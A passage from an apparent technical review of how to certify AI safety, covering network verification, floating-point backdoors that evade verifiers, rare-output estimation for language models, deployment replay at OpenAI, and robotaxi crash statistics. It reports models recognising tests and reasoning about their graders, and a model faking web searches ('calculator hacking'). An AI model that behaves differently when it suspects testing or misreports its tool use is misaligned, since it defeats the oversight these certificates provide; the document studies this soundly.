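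Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. One network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the verifier certified only 60.3%, partly because 14% of its checks reached the 1,000-second time limit.

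Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if a verifier can only query a model, proving a claim about every text up to a given length may require testing every such text. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, or pieces of words, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks a narrower property of GPT-2, namely whether small changes to the numbers that represent a text can change the predicted next token. At one setting the method certified 54% of 50 texts, but some of its results were unsound. Widening the safety margin removed the unsound results and reduced the share certified to 40%. The wider margin produced no unsound results in checks of 150 texts, some of which used a smaller model. If the texts were independent, this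 shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than 2% of texts would produce an unsound result.

### Replacing the camera with a model of its errors

Nobody can list all the images that a camera might produce when an aircraft is 2 metres left of a taxiway's centre line, so a verifier has no defined input set. One solution is to put an image generator in front of the network. A taxiing problem in the 2026 competition had only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. However, the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator can't produce snow.

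In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. They replaced the camera and the perception network with a table of the probability that the network reports each position, given the aircraft's true position, and analysed the resulting system with a probabilistic model checker. They estimated these probabilities from the network's errors on a set of representative images, with confidence intervals to allow for the set's limited size.

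Suppose the network wrongly reports "right" for 10 of 1,000 images taken on the left. The 95% interval for this error rate is 0.5% to 1.8%, and it can be used directly in an interval model like the one for the gripper. This makes the analysis manageable and accounts for sampling error in the table. It doesn't account for images unlike those in the collection, such as images of a taxiway under repair.

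A bigger weakness is that errors in consecutive frames may be correlated. Suppose the aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the network is wrong five times in a row, and the network is wrong on 1% of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability that five given frames are all wrong is 10⁻¹⁰. If the errors are caused by glare from a low sun that lasts for several seconds, the probability could be close to 1%, which is 100 million times as high. The table of errors on single images is the same in both cases, so engineers need continuous video to tell them apart, and they may have to add glare to the model as a separate state.

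### Errors in the proof itself

Computers round numbers, so the order and precision of a calculation can change its result. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. Many verifiers ignore this rounding and treat the network's arithmetic as exact. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that an attacker can exploit the difference to find images that fool a network, even though a verifier has declared the network safe for those images.

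Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added neurons that calculate sums like the one above and change the network's answers when the result indicates a particular precision or order of addition. One altered version was right 98.11% of the time in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another failed on a graphics processor when given one image at a time but worked normally when given ten at a time.

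Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, and all of them missed both the backdoor triggered by precision and the best-hidden backdoor triggered by the order of addition. The pair's second backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, though a different environment could trigger it. In networks that nobody has tampered with, rounding usually matters only when two outputs are almost equal. But a proof that ignores rounding gives no protection against a supplier who wants to deceive the inspector.

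The remedy is to verify the calculation that will actually run. Szász and colleagues explain that a verifier can give correct bounds if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules. Fixed-point arithmetic, which uses a set number of digits after the point, makes rounding error easier to limit. Analysing the program code directly is still difficult. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tried general software verifiers on 912 problems. After 900 seconds per problem, most verdicts were inconclusive and 3% were wrong.

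Ordinary software bugs can also invalidate a proof's guarantees. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most arose at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the unverified code broke assumptions that the proofs relied on. They also built a testing tool for these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

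*TorchLean* (2026) notes that many machine learning bugs are of this kind, such as two programs preparing the data differently. It reduces the danger by running and verifying a single definition of the network, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Verifiers can themselves have bugs. In the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A tool can guard against this by exporting its proof for a much simpler program to check. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a checker that uses exact fractions, so its result doesn't depend on rounding in the original tool. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

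Proof checkers can accept statements that are unproved or false. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make an unproved statement look proved. An optional Lean command also relies on the whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have allowed people to "prove" false statements. The paper recommends an independent checker that accepts only a short list of assumptions and blocks such commands.

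No checker can verify that the world model is right. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested a simple checker and a stricter one based on Lean by planting errors in proofs about games and in the rules of the games. Neither checker detected any of the 18 errors in the rules. Both rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but only the stricter one caught the three mismatches between two versions of the model and the three reversed bounds.

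## Experiments on language models

Nobody can yet formally verify much about a large language model, so most evidence about its risk comes from running it. Suppose a bank wants to show that its chatbot reveals one customer's details to another in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Here, a scenario is a whole conversation, or a whole task if the model is an agent with tools such as a browser or code editor.

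All three errors reappear. If the bank tests 500 conversations and finds no leak, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, which is 60 times the threshold, so the sampling error alone rules out a certificate. Simulation error arises if the test uses a mock database that never times out, but the real one does. Distribution-modelling error arises if the bank's staff write the test questions in clear, complete sentences, but real customers paste in parts of emails and change the subject.

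### Error bars for test questions

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies standard statistics to tests of language models, which usually consist of a fixed list of questions. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so the score has a margin of error, as in an opinion poll.

Test questions often come in clusters. Suppose the bank writes five questions about each of 60 account histories, and the chatbot fails on 30 of the 300. Failures on the same history tend to occur together, like crashes in variations of one traffic scene. For clusters of equal size, the standard error is

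√[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

where p is the failure rate, n the number of questions, m the number per history, and ρ the correlation between results from the same history. With p at 10%, the 95% intervals are:

| Correlation within a history | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6% to 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| 1 | 2.4% to 17.6% |

At a correlation of 0.5, doubling the number of questions per history reduces the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.9 percentage points. Doubling the number of histories instead reduces it to 2.1. Adding histories therefore improves precision more than adding questions to each one, a lesson reflected in the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026).

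These intervals rely on the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept it for tests with thousands of questions but show that on small, specialised ones it usually makes error bars far too narrow. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian ones, and provide software for them.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next word. With normal randomness and 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

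Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the results to correct for this. The weights can vary wildly over a long answer, as they can over a long simulated drive. One remedy is to add the vector only for the first few tokens and let the unmodified model generate the rest. Feng and colleagues similarly made their simulated traffic adversarial only at dangerous moments.

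The method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. It gives an estimate, not a bound, and the estimate will be too low if the modified model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original is capable of. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 ordinary samples. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and nobody has checked those by direct sampling. The plain-sampling values used for comparison are also rough, since 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 4.8 to 18 in 10,000.

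Small changes in wording greatly changed the chance of a harmful answer. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about 1 in a million. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request 25 times, without trying to trick Phi-4, and for the worst version the chance was 19%. If only 1 user in 1,000 chose that version and the rest used the original, the average risk would be about 200 times the risk for the original, so testing only the original wording would miss nearly all of the risk.

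### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between prompts to predict what will happen in a much larger deployment. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest of these probabilities follow a pattern:

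−log(elicitation probability of the riskiest 1 in n prompts) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They fit C and k to the ten riskiest test prompts and extrapolate to larger n. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula makes it shrink by a third again with every further factor of ten:

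| Riskiest prompt out of | Chance of the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the second one had been 1 in 32,000, the last line would be 1 in 81.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Another version of Claude wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a 95% upper bound should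 be too low in at most 5%.

In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was writing one fixed sentence containing instructions, because calculating a model's probability of writing a given sentence takes little compute. The results were better in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. Its average error was a factor of about 1.5. The largest simulated deployment had 500,000 prompts, while popular models answer billions a day. Jones and colleagues give no margin of error for their forecasts and assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

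Angell and colleagues used their own estimates in a similar forecast and accurately predicted the worst case among unseen prompts. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to the test set. Almost every unseen prompt was therefore another version of a request in the test set, and predicting the worst case among such prompts is easier than predicting what new users will ask.

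### Looking inside the network

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction, when the probability is too small to estimate from a limited number of samples. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. They found the true probabilities by running each model about 4.3 billion times per kind of input, and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear as the top prediction even once.

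Two of their methods use importance sampling, with the network's gradients as a guide to inputs that make the token more likely. Another, called quadratic logit decomposition, needs no such inputs:

1. Run the model on random inputs and record the activations just before the output, a list of 512 numbers for each input.
2. Split each list into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other.
3. Combine every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations.
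4. Calculate the share of these that would make the model output the token.

The importance-sampling methods were more accurate, but Wu and Hilton still see promise in the other approach because searching for a dangerous input is sometimes hopeless. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that gives a particular output would take impossibly long, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the scrambled values as random.

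None of these methods gives a bound. Step 3 assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that this assumption mainly makes the estimates for rare events too high. Importance sampling is more dangerous because it often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and its estimate then falls to zero.

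Later work applies these ideas to larger models and whole answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method on school maths problems with variable numbers, where a small set of inputs causes failures at disproportionately high rates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation to estimate how often a model writes at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a short prompt. Using at most 3,700 prompts per model, it estimates a rate of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nearly all of the GPT-5.4 failures, the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

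A program made the prompts in that experiment by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small language model, so they were unlike what people ask. Changing the small model changed the estimates by up to a factor of 100. One Nemotron model exceeded the limit for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for only 0.93% of those built from another model's. A safety filter also blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude, so Claude's figure describes the model and the filter together. Eshra and colleagues say that their numbers allow comparisons between models but do not estimate rates in real use.

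### Replaying real conversations

The best source of realistic prompts is what users have already typed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these prompts to predict a new model's misbehaviour. The researchers take random conversations with the current model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

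Forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the categories of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests, which are built from prompts that have caused trouble before.

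The evidence is weaker for exact rates. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, before the release. These forecasts were not statistically significantly better than the older tests or than guessing that rates would stay the same. They improved the method and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. In the final corrected analysis, the new forecasts were somewhat better than the older tests (p = 0.047) but no better than guessing that rates would stay the same.

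The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. If the threshold had been 1 in 10,000, the model would have passed easily based on the forecast, but its real rate would have been 3.5 times the limit.

Williams and colleagues traced this error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations after the release, which splits the difference much as Theorem 1 does:

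real rate − forecast = [real rate − rate in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations] + [rate in replayed GPT-5.4 conversations − rate in replayed GPT-5.2 conversations]

The first bracket compares real and replayed use of the same model, so it measures simulation error. The second compares two sets of prompts in the same test setting, so it measures distribution-modelling error. Simulation error caused most of the largest mistakes. Without it, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the test ran the model through different software from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

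Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the model acts on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4, shown a real ending and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids. This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so the judge may have missed the simulator's mistakes. Even a simulation that looks real can produce failures at the wrong rate.

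Replayed conversations become out of date when a new model attracts new uses, and outsiders generally can't get them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for such old conversations, though all of them were with OpenAI's models.

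The same study contains something close to a certificate. After the release of GPT-5.4, an automated audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new kinds of misbehaviour. If the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times, and there are no more than ten new kinds, then with 95% confidence none occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This bound covers ChatGPT conversations without attachments, from users who let OpenAI use their data. The assumption about the audit is the weak point, because the main evidence for it is that the method would have caught calculator hacking. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in the data.

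### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a gripper, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the prompt can reveal the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, along with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

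A model may be able to recognise a test without thinking about being tested while taking it. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use. It reasoned about how it was being overseen or graded, which OpenAI calls metagaming, in 62% to 76% of runs, compared with 0.12% in real use. These counts miss runs in which the model recognised the test but didn't write that it had. In replayed conversations, all the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

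The effect on a certificate is easy to calculate. Let a be the model's failure rate when it believes it is in a test and b its failure rate when it believes the situation is real. If it takes a share t of tests and a share u of real situations for tests, then

failure rate in tests = t × a + (1 − t) × b

failure rate in use = u × a + (1 − u) × b

simulation error = (t − u) × (b − a)

Suppose the bank's chatbot recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. It never leaks data when it believes it is being tested, and leaks data in 1 of every 1,000 conversations it believes are real. It would then leak data in 1 of every 100,000 tests and 95 of every 100,000 real conversations. A certificate based on the tests would be calculated correctly, but it would describe how the chatbot behaves when it believes it is being tested.

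Making tests more realistic reduces t − u, but reducing it enough is hard. The bank doesn't know b, so a proof without further assumptions has to allow for the chatbot always failing when it believes the situation is real. The difference t − u must then be smaller than the error the certificate can tolerate, which is below 1 in 10,000. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.2's rate of suspecting a test could be as high as 14%, compared with 5.4% in real use. That difference could produce a simulation error of 8.6 percentage points.

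OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, accepts in a revision made six days after publication that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It says readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Certificates and the prompts they cover

Several recent papers give real bounds for language models, which hold either with a stated confidence or with certainty. They differ mainly in which prompts the bound covers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the measure a buyer would want, the probability that the model completes its next n tasks without a failure when each kind of task occurs as often as it does in practice, but most certificates cover something much narrower.

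*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Sampling many answers gives the exact binomial bounds. The paper's new method treats all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token, and searches it for harmful branches. The probabilities of the harmful branches found so far add up to a lower bound on the risk, with no statistical uncertainty. The method can therefore show that the risk is at least a certain size, but it cannot show that the model is safe.

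*BEAVER* (2025) explores a similar tree and also gives an upper bound on the risk. If safe branches account for 90% of the probability, unsafe branches for 2%, and unexplored branches for the remaining 8%, the risk is between 2% and 10%. The paper extends these results from single prompts to a stated distribution of adversarial prompts, with 95% confidence.

*Lumos* (2025) combines a fixed request with randomly chosen jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around the model's safeguards, and uses a sample of 50 to bound the probability of a safe answer. Even for the requests that Qwen3-4B handled best, the lower bound was only 79%. *C-SafeGen* (2026) uses conformal methods to put an upper bound on the risk of a model with a safety filter, and corrects for trying several filter settings. Such bounds hold for prompts from the same distribution as the data used to calculate them.

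Safety guarantees weaken as a conversation gets longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 turns is only 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gives a tighter guarantee. It sorts turns into types, bounds the risk within each type and in moving between types, and assumes the worst possible sequence.

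| Work | Prompts that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | One fixed prompt |
| *BEAVER* | One fixed prompt, or a stated distribution of adversarial prompts |
| *Lumos* | One fixed request with a randomly chosen jailbreak |
| *C-SafeGen* | Prompts from the same distribution as the calibration data |
| *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness* | The worst sequence of turn types that the model of the conversation allows |

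Even knowing the exact risk of each tested prompt would not save the bank much testing. Suppose it draws 1,000 prompts at random from real use and proves that each has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a leak. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of all prompts could still fail to meet that limit, and the chatbot might leak data every time it receives one of them. The bound on the overall risk is therefore about 0.3%, or 30 times the threshold of 1 in 10,000. To certify that threshold, the bank would need such a proof for about 33,000 random prompts, slightly more than the number of failure-free conversations needed to establish the same claim by simple counting.

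An agent's steps within a task are not independent either, because each depends on the ones before it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that this breaks an assumption behind the standard bounds, and suggests methods that tolerate such dependence. A simpler solution is to count each complete task as one result, as Vincent and colleagues do with robots, but then a day-long task yields only one data point. Every update to the underlying model also restarts the count, so a bank that needs 30,000 completed tasks may not finish the test before the next update.

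## Records from systems in use

The most direct evidence about a system comes from using it. A record of real drives or tasks involves no simulator or traffic model, so it has no simulation error or distribution-modelling error, and the observed failure rate differs from the true one only by sampling error. But collecting the record means exposing the public to the system before this evidence exists. The record is also limited to past drives, while the purpose of a certificate is to cover future ones.

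### How many miles a claim needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the US then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if they were as safe as human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second.

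The arithmetic still holds, but fleets are now much larger. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, roughly 100 million of them in the previous six months. It publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same cities. Its percentages imply these counts:

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo |
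|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

These numbers are large enough to establish a difference. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the last row, Waymo's rate would be 85% below the human rate. The count of three could still rise, because Waymo leaves out crashes for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

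Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes, which it does not report separately. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving on comparable streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about six vehicles in fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet with half the human risk would average three, but human drivers would also have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Showing that a fleet has halved the risk takes about 540 million miles, which Waymo would reach in late 2027 at its recent pace, though a much safer fleet could show its advantage sooner.

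Dividing the record by city causes the same problem. Waymo (2026) calculated that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the first 5.4 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta. By June, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there, and the expected number was about 1.9. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction for Atlanta, but a human driver would have had a 15% chance of having no such crashes over the same distance.

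The threshold a certificate has to meet may be much stricter than the human average. If a drive averages 5 miles, Waymo has completed about 54 million drives. Three crashes with serious injuries give a 95% upper bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per drive, which is below the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷. But crashes with any reported injury occur on 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ of drives, about seven times the threshold. If the limit is one death per billion drives, as converted earlier from the survey figure, the fleet needs 15 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit.

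### Choosing the human benchmark

Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while US rules long required robotaxi companies to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. The result depends heavily on that judgement:

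| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Rate compared with human drivers' police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 83% higher |
| Those a person would or might have reported | 64 | 68% lower |
| Only those a person would have reported | 25 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row. Its 95% interval runs from 60% to 75% below the human rate, but this covers only sampling error. The advantage would disappear only if the estimated human rate were about three times too high, which seems unlikely. The researchers' independence from Waymo also helps. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund.

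Benchmarks can still differ by more than that. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo raises the human figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do neither, and they cover a wider urban area and different years. The injury crash rate of Waymo's cars is 90% lower than the benchmark by Waymo's method and 76% lower by Teoh and colleagues'. For crashes of all kinds in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues' figure is 35%.

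Waymo's cars are newer than most, but that explains little of its advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's injury claims were 92% less frequent than those for all drivers and 90% less frequent than those for drivers of recent models. Empty cars explain a little more of the advantage, because they leave fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in Teoh and colleagues' main count.

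The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo and Teoh et al. both say that beating this average does not by itself make a fleet safe enough.

Most other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can make these comparisons for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates leave such companies out. It includes every company by comparing the mix of crash types, but this method doesn't measure how often crashes happen. Cruise, a robotaxi company that stopped driverless service in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that a person would or might have reported to the police. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from that count whether its fleet was safe.

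### Failure rates too low to test

Some failure thresholds are too low for any fleet's records to confirm. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software for aircraft and other critical systems, where the target is often 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing to this level would take far too long. The zero-failure rule requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers.

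Butler and Finelli also considered redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only when all three fail in the same hour, then independent failures would put the risk at 10⁻⁹ per hour. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Checking that the programs fail independently enough would take about as much testing as checking the whole system.

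Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If an assessor knows nothing else about a program, t hours without a failure give it roughly an even chance of surviving another t hours. Its chance of surviving is 95% for only the next t/19 hours. A program that has run for 19 years without a failure therefore has about a 95% chance of running for one more year without one.

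The limit depends on how quickly a system accumulates experience. A robot fleet that took over 80% of Amazon's stowing would complete the 30,000 stows needed for a threshold of 10⁻⁴ in under two minutes. An aircraft fleet that flies 10 million hours a year would need 300 years to fly 3 billion.

### Adding a prior belief

Assessors usually know something about a system before its first drive. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate and which few engineers could defend. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million". Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, it uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous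 Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars.

Let c be the assessor's confidence that the risk is at most g, a target stricter than the threshold θ. If the car completes n drives without a crash, the least favourable prior puts probability c exactly at g and the rest just above θ. These are the worst good car and the best bad car that the belief allows, so they are the hardest to tell apart. Bayes' rule then gives

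confidence that the risk is at most θ = c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)ⁿ]

Suppose θ is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and g is 10⁻⁷. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence has odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the car and needs 19 to 1 for 95%. Each million drives without a crash multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so the car needs 3.9 million drives. The answer changes a lot with the starting confidence:

| Prior confidence that the risk is at most 10⁻⁷ | Crash-free drives needed for 95% confidence |
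|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4 million |
| 80% | 3.9 million |
| 90% | 1.9 million |
| 94% | 0.5 million |

The zero-failure rule needs 6 million drives, so a weak prior makes the task harder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the method could make testing feasible for assessors who already have relatively high confidence. That is correct, but in the last row nearly all the confidence comes from the prior. If the 94% comes from simulation, the assessor must already have allowed for the chance that the simulator is wrong.

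The two 95% figures also have different meanings. Under the zero-failure rule, a car whose failure rate is above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. The Bayesian figure is the assessor's probability that this particular car's failure rate is below the threshold, and it is only as reliable as the assessor's prior belief.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to records that contain failures, since AI systems do fail in operation. After a single crash, the assessor's partial belief is no longer enough, because a sceptic could claim that the 80% was confidence in a nearly perfect car, which the crash has ruled out. The assessor therefore also has to state a limit on how good the car could be. If that limit is 10⁻⁸, one crash raises the requirement from 3.9 million drives to about 11 million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using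 Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for failures that influence each other, and finds that consecutive failures require more testing than the same number spread out.

The method could also help limit the public's exposure while the record is still short. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates. At each stage, the assessor only has to support a claim about a limited period ahead.

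### Predicted and observed risk

Operating records can also show whether earlier risk estimates were accurate, as they did for the Space Shuttle. In an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. NASA later estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 by the end of the program.

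The managers' mistake was mostly simulation error, because their optimistic estimate effectively ignored two ways the shuttle could fail. Challenger broke up after a rubber seal failed on an unusually cold morning, and Columbia after foam from its own fuel tank damaged a wing. Challenger's last launch was also colder than any earlier one, so part of that failure was a mistake about the environment. Sampling error can't explain the managers' mistake, because their figure did not come from a sample.

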